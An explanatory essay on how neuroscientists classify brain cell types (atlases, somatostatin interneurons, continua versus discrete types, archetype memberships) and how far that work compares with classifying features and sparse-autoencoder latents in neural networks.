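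In November 2026, researchers published an atlas of the primate basal ganglia, a set of deep brain structures involved in movement, as part of a package of 28 papers. According to The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026), the atlas divides 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets into 61 groups, including some subtypes that nobody had described in detail. This number is not comparable with the mouse total of 5,322, because it covers one part of the brain and counts consensus groups across three species. The project also introduced a standard naming system, meant to support an atlas of the whole primate brain.

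### Names, identifiers and tools

A taxonomy is useful to other laboratories only if they can refer to its types and recognise them in their own data. Names alone are unreliable because researchers have used different ones for the same subclass, such as "pyramidal tract neurons", "subcerebral projection neurons" and "L5 ET neurons". Callaway and colleagues chose "L5 ET neurons" because it is accurate for more species and cortical areas.

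*Common Cell type Nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (2020) sets out a convention for naming cell types and lists identifiers where they exist. One type is named "L6 IT Car3" and has the identifier ILX:0770159. The name means that the cell is in layer 6, its axon stays within the forebrain, and it uses the gene Car3. If later evidence showed that part of this description was wrong, researchers could change the name and keep the identifier, so older data would still refer to the same entry.

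The Cell Ontology, a public catalogue of cells from the whole body, also gives each type a stable identifier, and adds a written definition and links to broader types. One entry can have several parents, so an interneuron can belong both with other inhibitory neurons and with other cells of the cortex. This helps when a cell's location and its RNA place it in two separate hierarchies, a difficulty that Yuste and colleagues raise. They also recommend releasing a cell taxonomy in numbered versions, as geneticists did with the human genome. Early versions of the genome changed a lot, and later ones became more stable.

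Researchers can explore several of these datasets through the *ABC Atlas*, a public website run by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. The institute's *MapMyCells* tool compares a user's cells with a reference dataset and assigns them names from an existing taxonomy. Two laboratories that use the same reference can therefore count the same types without clustering their data separately. The tool can only assign names from the chosen taxonomy, so someone still has to examine the cells that fit poorly to recognise a new type.

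### Lists that are nearly complete

In a few cases, researchers have come close to a complete list. One such list covers the bipolar cells of the mouse retina, which carry signals from light-sensitive cells towards the neurons that connect the eye to the brain. According to Yuste and colleagues, RNA sequencing, recordings of activity and detailed electron microscopy all lead to essentially the same 15 types.

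Cell types were easier to identify in the retina than in the cortex, partly because anatomists had already described many of the retina's types, which differ clearly in shape and function. The retina also has an unusually regular layout, in which cells of one type tend to be evenly spaced and together cover the whole retina. Researchers can therefore use spacing to check a type they have defined by other measurements. If the type leaves gaps, it may be missing some members, and if its cells crowd together, it may contain two types.

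The neurons of the worm *C. elegans* are easier still to classify. An adult hermaphrodite, the more common sex, has 302 neurons, and nearly all of them appear in the same places in every animal. Each has its own name, and biologists have traced its descent from the fertilised egg. In 1986, White and colleagues used electron microscope images of the worm's wiring to sort the 302 neurons into 118 classes, many of which contain only two cells. Later researchers could propose different classes, but they would not find a large population of neurons missing from the list. A mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons, and researchers cannot match individual neurons from one mouse to another.

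## Why do neuroscientists still disagree about cell types?

Neuroscientists have a complete list of the worm's neurons but nothing like it for the mouse cortex. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) describes the debate over what defines a cell type as unresolved and notes that different research groups or methods of analysis sometimes produce inconsistent classifications. Researchers disagree about how finely to divide the cells, whether neighbouring types have real boundaries, and whether a cluster of cells with similar RNA is a lasting type or a temporary state.

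### How many kinds of somatostatin interneuron?

Interneurons that contain somatostatin are the most varied of the main groups of inhibitory cells in the cortex. Researchers knew of several kinds before RNA sequencing. Besides Martinotti cells, there are some that send their axons to layer 4 and a few with long axons that reach other cortical areas. Agmon and Barth (2024), in *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, follow what happened to the number of proposed types once sequencing began:

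| Cells sequenced | Somatostatin types |
|---|---|
| One of the first large single-cell studies | 3 |
| Visual cortex | 6 |
| Visual cortex and part of the motor cortex | About 20 |
| Cortex and hippocampus | 45 |
| Whole brain | 73 |

Part of this growth comes from sampling more of the brain. Of the 45 types, 14 occur only in the hippocampus, and only 38 of the 73 are wholly or mainly cortical. The count for the cortex alone therefore went from about 20 to 31 to 38, which is still a large increase for someone who wants to use the list in an experiment.

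Agmon and Barth, who study these cells in the laboratory, would stop at about ten supertypes. The study with 45 types grouped its types into 12 supertypes, ten of them cortical. Nine of those ten each match a single group in the whole-brain atlas, and the tenth matches three, so the supertypes changed much less than the types did. The supertypes also match reasonably well with 13 types that other researchers defined by shape, electrical behaviour and RNA together, although three supertypes each cover two of the 13 and another two share one. Some agreement was likely anyway, because both schemes use RNA.

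Agmon and Barth know of no reported differences in function between clusters finer than supertypes. They suspect that many of these clusters reflect a cell's depth in the cortex, its recent activity, or the state of the brain when researchers collected the cell. They compare this to plant taxonomy, where flower structure is constant within a species but leaves may be smaller in the sun and larger in the shade. They argue that recent cell taxonomies give too much weight to traits that, like leaves, vary with conditions.

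They also find the newest list hard to use. Its somatostatin clusters are numbered 756 to 828, and its supertypes 1 to 19. The earlier supertypes were at least named after prominent genes, although almost none of those genes is specific to one supertype. Dividing an experiment's cells among 73 types, or even 38, would also defeat the purpose of classifying them, which is to simplify the data.

Researchers who build fine-grained atlases can reasonably reply that a taxonomy that stops where RNA agrees with shape could miss real differences. For example, neurogliaform cells in the deep cortex all belong to one subclass, but their RNA suggests that some come from a different part of the embryonic brain than the rest. According to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2026), some researchers treat RNA clusters as the primary types, instead of adjusting them to match the traditional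 ones, because older methods gave only a limited picture of the cells in the brain. In a Simons Foundation (2022) article, Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute says that single-cell methods can profile very large numbers of cells comprehensively and without bias.

Researchers can also use a detailed atlas without using its finest level. Callaway and colleagues accept that many boundaries among the finest clusters are ambiguous, but discarding the whole level would also lose distinct types such as chandelier cells. Agmon and Barth themselves expect detailed RNA data to help in choosing genes for new experimental tools. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether every cluster should count as a type than about whether to collect the detailed data.

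### Do the types have boundaries?

A clustering program will usually find clusters, even in cells that vary smoothly. *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics* (2018) points out that its own clustering method divides a smooth gradient into several groups. The researchers therefore checked pairs of clusters by measuring how much better each cell fitted one than the other. When they compared basket cells with the cells that contact the start of other neurons' axons, the scores formed two separate peaks, so the boundary was real. Many other clusters appeared to blend into one another.

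Patch-seq let researchers test whether a neuron's shape and electrical behaviour vary smoothly with its RNA. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, analysed the Patch-seq neurons from the motor cortex census. A program given only a cell's electrical properties could usually identify its broad family, such as parvalbumin or somatostatin cells, from the ten most similar cells, although two families of excitatory neurons overlapped strongly.

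Within families, the boundaries between types mostly disappeared. Types with similar RNA tended to have similar electrical behaviour. Over 200 pairs of types, the correlation between distance in RNA and distance in electrical behaviour was 0.60. Variation within single types is better evidence of continuity, because separate types could also resemble their neighbours. In one type, cells differed in their rebound, the change in voltage after an inhibiting current ends. Those with a low rebound had RNA close to that of a neighbouring type whose rebound was also low.

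Scala and colleagues conclude that the tree of cortical cell types may resemble a banana tree, whose leaves are few and big, more than an olive tree, which has a great many little leaves. If so, a complete inventory of types may be impossible, because cells would not fall into separate kinds. The researchers acknowledge that technical problems and a cell's exact location could explain some of the variation. Some types were also rare or missing in their sample.

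A much larger map of neuron shapes suggests the same conclusion for excitatory neurons. Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, used electron microscope images of more than 30,000 such neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse. They trained a neural network to summarise each neuron's dendrites as 32 numbers. During training, the network received two altered copies of the same neuron, perhaps rotated or missing a few branches, and learned to give both similar numbers, so the researchers did not have to choose in advance which aspects of shape to measure.

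Whether such data contain types is a matter of degree. Suppose two equally common types have average values of −1 and 1 on some measurement. If the standard deviation within each type is 0.5, cells halfway between the averages are only about 27% as common as cells at either average, and the two types are obvious. If it is 1, cells at the halfway point are slightly more common than cells at either average, so the data have a single peak. A program that has to find two groups will still return two.

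Weis and colleagues made artificial data with 20 known clusters, varied the overlap between them, and clustered the data many times from random starting points. When the clusters were well separated, the results agreed best if the program looked for 20. With heavy overlap, no number stood out, and none did for the real neurons either. The main exceptions were in the deeper layers. In layer 5, about 17% of the cells formed a distinct group with large tufts of dendrites, another 4% had long, sparse dendrites, and the remaining 80% or so varied continuously.

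The best counterargument, which Weis and colleagues accept, is that some unmeasured property could still separate the cells. Their data contain an example. Some neurons in layer 6 send axons to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, while others keep theirs within the cortex. Experts treat these as different types, but their dendrites can be indistinguishable, and the map did not include axons. Cells can therefore belong to discrete types even if their shapes form a continuum. However, there is always another property left to measure, so the counterargument becomes convincing only when someone names the property and shows that it divides the cells.

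Pooling data from several animals can also hide boundaries between cell types, if each animal has the same separate types at slightly different values. Pastoll, Garden and colleagues (2020) tested this in a part of the mouse brain that helps with navigation (*Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells*). The electrical properties of stellate cells there change from the top of the region to the bottom. Researchers had reason to expect this change to happen in distinct steps, because the region maps space at a few separate scales. Earlier studies typically recorded fewer than five cells per animal, which was too few to show whether it did.

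Pastoll and colleagues recorded 836 stellate cells from 27 mice and found that the cells' electrical properties varied continuously with position, even when they recorded as many as 55 cells from one mouse. These properties also differed between mice. A cell's position explained 38% of the variation in how much current it needed to fire, and position and mouse together explained 65%. Stellate cells remained clearly separate from the other neurons in the same layer, so a type can be distinct from other types without dividing naturally into subtypes. Pastoll and colleagues describe such a type as a group of points along a line instead of around a single centre.

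### Types and passing states

RNA sequencing records what a cell is doing at one moment, and two cells that look alike then may develop differently later. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* compares this to a children's story in which a minnow and a tadpole believe they are both fish until the tadpole grows legs. Two cells can also look different only because one has just been active.

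There is good evidence that many clusters are lasting types. Groups based on RNA agree well with groups based on chemical marks on DNA and its packaging, and some of these marks are very stable, such as those that keep one X chromosome switched off in each cell of female mammals. But two decades of research have found that experience can change these marks even in mature neurons, and in unpublished work mentioned in the essay, clustering picked out neurons in a seizure state. Researchers also disagree about whether gene activity that changes gradually across a brain structure reflects several subtypes or one type responding to its surroundings.

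The way researchers name cells suggests that they don't define types by gene expression alone. Tabansky, Stern and Pfaff (2015), in *Implications of Epigenetic Variability within a Cell Population for “Cell Type” Classification*, give the example of neurons that produce the signalling molecule orexin. In one strain of mice, these cells make a bacterial enzyme instead, but researchers still call them orexin neurons because of their location, development and usual function. Tabansky and colleagues propose treating a cell type like a species, whose members share essential properties but can vary in others. This allows a cell to change state without changing type, but researchers still have to decide which properties are essential.

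Researchers can move neurons to a different environment to see which cell-type labels still apply. In *Identity crisis*, Yang, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) grew cortical neurons from newborn mice in a dish for 14 days and compared their RNA with that of neurons from intact brains. Eight programs each assigned a label to every cell. With 14-day-old mice as the reference, 80% of the cultured cells fell into clusters where the programs mostly agreed on the subclass. The programs consistently agreed less on the finer types.

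The cultured cells had also changed state. Genes for producing energy and proteins were more active than in the brain, while genes for communication between neurons were less active. One group of inhibitory cells and one of excitatory cells matched no reference subclass well. Yang and colleagues suggest that these changes may have obscured the genes that normally identify a type. The data from the cultured cells were also lower quality, with fewer genes detected per cell, which could have weakened the matches. The experiment supports relying on subclasses more than on fine types when conditions change, but it doesn't show that the fine types in an intact brain are merely states.

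### Alternatives to one fixed list

If many cells lie between types, a taxonomy can record how far each cell belongs to several of them. Even Yuste and colleagues, who proposed a shared taxonomy based on RNA, wanted its definitions to be probabilistic and warned that settling on rigid ones too early would hide meaningful variation. Battaglia, Karagiannis and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types*, had already worked out a version of this for 200 neurons from young rats, using 43 measurements of each cell's position, electrical behaviour and chemical markers. Their program finds a few typical profiles, called archetypes, and gives cell $i$ a membership in each archetype $\alpha$:

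$$m_{i\alpha}=\left[\sum_{\lambda}\left(\frac{d_{i\alpha}}{d_{i\lambda}}\right)^{2/(\mu-1)}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $d_{i\alpha}$ is the distance between the cell's measurements and the archetype, the sum runs over all archetypes $\lambda$, and each cell's memberships add up to 1. A larger $\mu$ blurs the categories more. Suppose there are two archetypes, at distances of 4 and 5 from a cell. The memberships are 0.78 and 0.22 with $\mu=1.349$, the value that Battaglia and colleagues chose, and 0.64 and 0.36 with $\mu=1.8$.

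The table gives the main memberships of three real cells. The inhibitory archetypes are named after typical chemical markers, and "unidentified" is a leftover group of unusual cells.

| Cell | Parvalbumin | Somatostatin | VIP | NPY | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| i | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| f | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Cell i contains VIP and no somatostatin, although most of its electrical behaviour fits the somatostatin archetype. Cell f contains parvalbumin, somatostatin and NPY. An ordinary list would put both cells in the somatostatin group. By Battaglia and colleagues' criteria, 40% of the neurons clearly belonged to one archetype and 42% were atypical. No cells lay on the border between the parvalbumin and VIP archetypes, so the method can still reveal a clear boundary where one exists. It doesn't settle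 how many archetypes there should be, because the number depends on $\mu$, and all the cells merge into one group when $\mu$ is large enough.

Later methods use the same idea to separate type from state. The Transmitter's essay describes a model by Dylan Kotliar and colleagues in which a cell can run several gene programs at once. In mice kept in the dark or exposed to light, the model found programs related to recent activity both within and across cell types. A neuron can then have one label for its type and another for its recent activity. *Pareto optimality reveals an atlas of cellular archetypes* (2026) similarly places the cells of one type on a continuum between several specialised functions.

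Weis and colleagues prefer to describe an excitatory neuron along named axes of variation, such as its depth in the cortex and the lengths of different parts of its dendrites, instead of assigning it to a numbered shape. Some axes may have a function. In layer 4, certain neurons keep their dendrites out of layer 5, and the degree to which they avoid it correlated with how they responded to visual stimuli (0.41). Cortical depth explained only part of this correlation. Axes preserve differences that categories would discard, but they make it harder to count cells or say which ones a disease affects, because someone must first choose a cut-off.

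A knowledge graph can hold several of these descriptions together. Its nodes stand for things such as cell types, genes and shapes, and its links show how those things are related. The Transmitter's *Knowledge graphs can help make sense of the flood of cell-type data*, an essay by a leader of the cell census, argues that trees are too restrictive. Researchers don't always know which cells share a developmental origin, and in evolutionarily older parts of the brain the similarities in RNA may not form a simple tree. In a graph, the strength of a link can indicate whether two types are distinct or part of a continuum, and the graph can keep several versions of a taxonomy.

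The census researchers built such a graph for the motor cortex, called the Cell Type Knowledge Explorer. Visitors can search it by marker gene or by a traditional name such as "chandelier", and find data on RNA, shape, electrical behaviour and location from mice, marmosets and humans. This makes it easier to see where the evidence conflicts, but the builders still have to decide which groups of cells get a node.

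### What would validate a type?

Agmon and Barth propose a test that applies however researchers found the type. If a type evolved to do a particular job, its members should receive similar inputs, send their outputs to similar targets, and be active at similar times during a given behaviour. RNA alone can't show whether they do. As an analogy, they imagine Martian scientists who have sequenced every species on Earth but still can't tell whether leopards eat gazelles or the reverse.

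In zebrafish, types based on RNA pass only part of this test. Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025), in *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology*, found 66 such types in the optic tectum, a brain region that turns what the fish sees into movement. They measured the visual responses of 1,304 neurons and identified their types with nine marker genes. For six of the nine, neurons with the same marker responded more like one another than like the rest. But when the researchers sorted the responses into 17 kinds, none was specific to one RNA type. Neurons of the same type could also differ in shape and function depending on where they were, so position helps predict what a neuron does. This could mean that the types need to be divided further or that one type can have several functions.

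A neuron's job may also be hard to define by studying it alone. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* (2026) notes that a hippocampal neuron's response to a place can drift over time while the population still represents that place. The essay argues for judging types by their part in collective activity, and notes that genetically defined types rarely have fixed roles. By this standard, a valid type would need to affect the circuit consistently under given conditions, even if its effect changed when the animal did something else.

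To measure such effects, researchers need tools that reach all the cells of a type and no others, so they can record those cells or switch them on and off in a behaving animal. More than 560 studies have used a mouse line that targets every somatostatin interneuron at once, which can hide differences among them. Lines based on a narrower marker often reach unrelated cells as well. For example, the gene Calb2 is active in both somatostatin and VIP interneurons. Researchers can exclude the VIP cells by requiring both Calb2 and the somatostatin gene, but this combination may still include a few cells of another supertype. In 2024, Agmon and Barth could list seemingly specific mouse lines or gene combinations for only five of the ten cortical supertypes.

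## Does the comparison between cell types and features hold?

Neuroscientists still can't target many cell types precisely, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can switch off any unit in it. Even so, researchers often turn to biology for ideas about features, so it matters where cell types and features are alike and where they differ.

### Who has compared them?

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying image models one unit and one connection at a time, as biologists study cells. Their three main claims, modelled on those Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, are that networks consist of features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features form in different models. They called their claims speculative and pointed out that Schwann's claim about how cells form was badly wrong.

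The periodic table comparison is part of the last claim, which Olah and colleagues call universality. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could observe and catalogue a "periodic table of visual features" across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of unit in several image models: curve detectors, and detectors for places where fine detail meets a smooth area.

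The periodic table also orders elements by atomic number, so a gap in the numbers shows where an element is missing. Olah and colleagues propose no such number for features, so their table would list recurring features but wouldn't help researchers predict others.

Most published comparisons are with cells or neurons in general, and explicit comparisons between latents and neuronal cell types are hard to find. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things researchers use it for: neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits. A comparison with cells may hold for only some of these.

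Olah returned to the subject in a 2026 talk at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah asked neuroscientists to help study language models, arguing that the models also have neurons and are easier to study than brains. The attendee agreed with both points but thought the talk had gone badly. Many researchers who want to understand intelligent systems have already moved to AI, and those who stayed in neuroscience tend to care about animals and brains.

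Others reject the resemblance itself. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems are nothing like artificial networks and are wired differently. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about brains from networks, but the same method can be useful for studying both even if they work differently.

A more worrying objection is that the methods may not explain even a simple system. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* describes how Jonas and Kording applied many of neuroscience's techniques to a simulated microprocessor. They had complete access to a chip that engineers already understood, yet the Cosyne attendee's short answer to whether a neuroscientist could understand it is "no". So easy access to a network doesn't guarantee that a taxonomy of its parts will explain what it does.

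### How cells and latents differ

| | Brain cell | A network's own neuron | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist before anyone classifies it? | Yes | Yes | Only after someone trains a dictionary |
| Why do similar ones exist? | Evolution and development | Training of the network | Training of the network and of the SAE |
| Can researchers copy and rerun the whole system? | No | Yes | Yes |

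Two biologists who disagree about a cell's type still agree that the cell exists. A latent may have no counterpart after retraining with another seed, so the latent itself may be a mistake, as well as its label. A network's neurons are more like cells in this respect, and the findings from 2026 suggest that many neurons are easier to label than researchers had assumed.

But even a unit that certainly exists may be the wrong thing to classify. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) sorts the latents of one layer of Gemma 2 2B into "lobes", groups of latents that tend to fire in the same stretches of text. Latents in the same lobe also tend to lie near one another in activation space. The paper raises the question of whether single latents are the most natural unit, since such groups can be interpretable too.

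Cell types also have a history that explains why they exist. *Cell types as species* (Doyle, 2022) describes a theory in which each type has its own core regulatory complex, a set of proteins that switches on the type's characteristic genes and keeps them on. A new type arises when an existing complex changes, for example after a gene duplicates. In this theory, members of a type resemble one another because they have the same complex, and two species can share a type because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

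Training gives a network a history too, but its neurons don't divide or inherit anything from one another. Two models trained separately have no common ancestor. If both have curve detectors, it is probably because both learned from images full of curves, much as birds and bats evolved wings separately. Finetuned versions of one model do have a common ancestor, which fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that finetuning reuses the functions of existing neurons. A latent has a second history, the training of its dictionary, during which the sparsity penalty can create its own divisions.

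The training process may still be the best place to look for explanations. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conjecture that the rules of learning and development in brains are also far easier to understand than the results. This suggests asking how the data and the loss make a group of features useful. An answer could explain why networks learn curve detectors, but it might not settle which features count as curve detectors.

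The clearest advantage networks have over brains is that researchers can access them more fully. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that they can intervene at any point and at any time. Some of neuroscience's disputes therefore shouldn't arise for networks. Neuroscientists can often record only a few cells per animal, whereas interpretability researchers can study every latent in a dictionary. Neuroscientists who classify cells by RNA can also mistake a temporary state for a lasting type. Researchers who classify features by a network's weights can't make this mistake, because the weights normally stay fixed while the network runs.

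Better access doesn't remove continuous variation, though. Brains typically represent a continuous quantity with many neurons, each responding to a range of values that overlaps with the ranges of others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses this principle to explain why many latents might share one manifold. The curve detectors in *Zoom In* also work this way, since each responds most strongly to one orientation and together they cover the full circle. Recording their responses to a million more images would not show how many categories of orientation there are.

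### Do separate measurements agree?

Neuroscience's way of checking categories is probably the most useful thing to borrow from it. A cell type is more credible when sorting cells by RNA, shape and electrical behaviour gives the same group, as Patch-seq showed for subclasses. Beau (2025), in *Studying Neural Cell Types to Understand Neural Function*, gives a reason to expect such agreement. The molecules in a neuron influence its position, shape, connections and firing, so these properties share causes. Beau also warns that two properties can be correlated without either affecting the other. Experiments that remove or add something are needed to find out which properties matter.

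For features, the corresponding measurements are what activates a unit, what its weights connect to, and what changes when researchers alter it. Olah and colleagues used the first two for curve detectors, partly with methods from visual neuroscience:

- Images that they optimised to activate the units showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most.
- The units responded to artificial curves at the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
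- When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's response faded as the next one's grew.
- The weights showed that the units combine simpler curve and line detectors, and that later units use them to detect circles and spirals.

The researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the original, and the new circuit behaved much like it. This is strong evidence for a category, but it took detailed work on a single family of units.

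Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, developed a much cheaper method that can cover whole dictionaries. It relies on two tables inside a language model. The embedding table gives each token $t$ a vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ when the token enters the model, and the unembedding table has a vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ that the model uses to score $t$ as the next token. Leaving out a normalisation step, Liu and Deng compute two scores for latent $i$ and every token:

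$$\text{input}_i(t)=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_t \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i(t)=\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_t$$

The first estimates how strongly the token activates the latent, and the second how much the latent promotes the token. Two more calculations concern attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They estimate how an active latent changes what its token attends to in the next layer, and how much attention that token receives from others. These calculations need neither text nor a language model to write descriptions.

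Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". By the output score, an average of 24.0% of latents per layer were semantic in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. About 50% of the Gemma latents passed with looser cut-offs at the 25th percentile, and about 10% passed with stricter ones at the 75th. The measurements vary smoothly, with no natural place for a cut-off, so the number of semantic latents is as much a matter of choice as the number of somatostatin types. The spelling test could also exclude a latent that promotes "expired", "lapsed" and "void". The cut-offs had less effect on the pattern across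 layers, and for the output score, the ranking of layers by pass rate hardly changed over this range.

In Llama, the share of latents that pass by the input score is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model, while the share that pass by the output score starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. A taxonomy based on what latents read would therefore be very different from one based on what they write. The two scores give similar patterns in Gemma, but this is weak evidence of agreement because Gemma uses the same table for input and output, and its latents' encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned.

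Liu and Deng then switched off up to 100 semantic latents in each of 16 layers across the two larger models. For comparison, they switched off non-semantic latents that had decoder directions of similar length and fired at the same position.

| What changed | Semantic latents | Comparison latents |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the semantic latent's top token (median by layer) | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
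| Overall difference in next-token predictions (median KL divergence by layer) | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

A change of 0.8 in a token's score changes its odds against any unaffected token by a factor of about 2.2. The result in the first row is partly expected, since the comparison latents had no reason to affect that particular token, but the second row shows that the semantic latents also had larger effects overall. The weights and interventions clearly agree on the output side. Liu and Deng acknowledge that switching off a latent doesn't test the input score.

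Many latents that fail the semantic test may still have a function, and some strongly influence attention. Removing those identified from the weights as focusing attention on a few targets changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparison latents did. In Gemma, non-semantic latents tended to play a larger part in attention than semantic ones, although the two groups overlapped a lot. In Llama's early layers, the reverse was true. A taxonomy made only of topics and words would leave out these functions.

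The number of latents specialised for attention also rises and falls every two layers in Gemma, whose layers alternate between attending to nearby text and to the full text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and its latents don't show the pattern. Liu and Deng take this as a sign that latents inherit the structure of their model. However, the calculation includes the model's attention weights, so arbitrary directions might show the same pattern.

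In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared whole groupings instead of single latents. For small, simple networks, they measured the similarity of each pair of neurons in eight ways. Four were based on how the neurons respond to inputs, and four on how they affect the network's output or loss. For example, neurons A and B might both respond to a loop at the top of a handwritten digit, but A favours "9" and B counts against "4". Neuron C might respond to a long vertical stroke and also favour "9". Measures based on inputs would group A with B, while measures based on outputs could group A with C.

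The groupings usually agreed well within each half but little between the halves. If this also holds for latents in language models, input categories and output categories will need separate lists. A full counterpart to Patch-seq would take a random sample of latents, group them once by the passages that activate them, once by their weights and once by the effects of switching them off, and check whether the groups match.

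### Natural kinds or useful groups?

Disagreement between measurements raises the question of what a type is. Biologists have argued about what a species is for even longer than they have argued about what a cell type is, and Doyle compares the two debates. The table applies the main positions to latents.

| View of types | Two latents belong together if | What a taxonomy could offer |
|---|---|---|
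| Like chemical elements | They share a defining property, whatever model they come from | One list for all models |
| Like lineages | They have a common origin | A list for one model and its finetuned versions |
| Clusters of properties | They share most of several properties that a common cause keeps together | Types with exceptions and blurred edges |
| Useful groups | Grouping them helps with a task | A list for that task |

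A periodic table of features would classify features the way chemistry classifies elements. Any atom with atomic number 79 is gold, wherever it came from, and a curve detector would be a curve detector in any model. This standard requires a property that all members of a category and only those members have, and that explains the other traits they share. Doyle reports an argument that cell types don't meet it. Most categories of latents would fail too. For example, latents about time share a topic, but that topic doesn't explain how each one affects the model.

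Doyle describes growing support among philosophers of biology for a less demanding kind of natural kind, the property cluster. A member doesn't need every property in the cluster, but a common cause must explain why the properties occur together, as the core regulatory complex might for a cell type. Curve detectors are a good candidate because their responses, connections and uses fit together and they recur in several models. For a typical latent, researchers would still have to show that the common cause lies in the language model and not in the SAE's loss.

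Researchers can also test directly for distinct types. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) tests for them in the mouse visual cortex, where earlier models had found no well-separated groups of neurons by function. Its network learns a vector for each neuron to help predict that neuron's activity, and an extra loss term pulls the vectors into clusters. If clear types exist, the extra term should make the predictions better or the clusters more consistent. Adding a similar term to SAE training could show whether grouping latents reduces accuracy.

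None of this is necessary if types are merely useful groups. Doyle quotes the biologist Allon Klein, who called the cell type "poorly defined and incredibly useful". A safety team could keep a category for deception because it helps with audits, even if the latents in it have nothing else in common. But the team could not treat the number of latents in that category as a fact about the model, since another team might draw the boundary elsewhere.

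Pluralists accept several classification schemes at once, each for its own purpose. Many biologists already separate the idea of a species, which they take to be a lineage, from the tests for it. Two diverging populations may start to look different before or after they stop interbreeding, so biologists who rely on different tests will disagree about the cases in between. Doyle suggests that cell types may have a similar grey zone. Features pose a harder problem, because researchers haven't agreed on an underlying idea comparable to lineage.

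Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for one true decomposition of a network into features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the nature of features unclear and expresses hope that better theory will help carve networks "at their joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects to the assumption that one true decomposition exists. It argues that feature splitting looks like a failure only to someone who makes that assumption, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention.

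The evidence on dictionary size and random seeds supports pluralism for many latents, but the latents that appear in nearly every run suggest that some divisions don't depend only on people's purposes. Faults such as absorption still matter under pluralism, because a label that hides gaps in what a latent detects can mislead people whatever their purpose.

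## Can fixed categories and free text be combined?

Researchers can give the same latent more than one kind of label if no single classification suits every purpose. A description can record in detail what the latent does, and a category lets an analyst count it together with similar latents. Several projects have combined the two, although some of the best evidence comes from outside interpretability.

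### Different words for the same thing

Free text is hard to count because people rarely choose the same words. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied this in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), when computer users often had to type the right name for what they wanted. In each of the five areas they examined, the chance that two people favoured the same term for an object was below 0.20.

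This figure also limits how common the most popular term can be. If people choose independently and a share $p_i$ of them picks term $i$, the chance that two of them agree is $\sum_i p_i^2$. If this sum is below 0.20, no $p_i$ can exceed $\sqrt{0.20}$, or about 0.45. On average, then, more than half of people use a word other than the most popular one.

As a remedy, Furnas and colleagues proposed storing many names for each object. In a passage that the blogger Durusau quotes, they report that lists of aliases, weighted by how likely each one is, can improve success rates by a factor of three to five.

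These results concern people, but language models vary their wording too. Van der Ben and colleagues found this when they gave the same latents to two explainers. Comparing descriptions by meaning instead of spelling helps only partly, because two descriptions can get a high similarity score and still differ in important ways.

### Growing a list from free text

Labellers can write freely at first, and researchers can turn the results into a fixed list afterwards. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, did this for a language model that they had trained to write novels:

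1. A language model read 3,600 generated texts with their prompts and proposed short labels for recurring patterns. Its instructions ruled out formatting and one-off names.
2. A program removed differences in spelling, capitals and formatting between labels.
3. The program turned each label into a vector and grouped labels that lay within a set distance of one another.
4. A language model reviewed each group, removed duplicates and merged labels that were nearly the same.

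This left a list of 1,632 labels. The review in the last step matters because the vectors for "expired documents", "lapsed documents" and "valid documents" could all be close together, but only the first two should merge.

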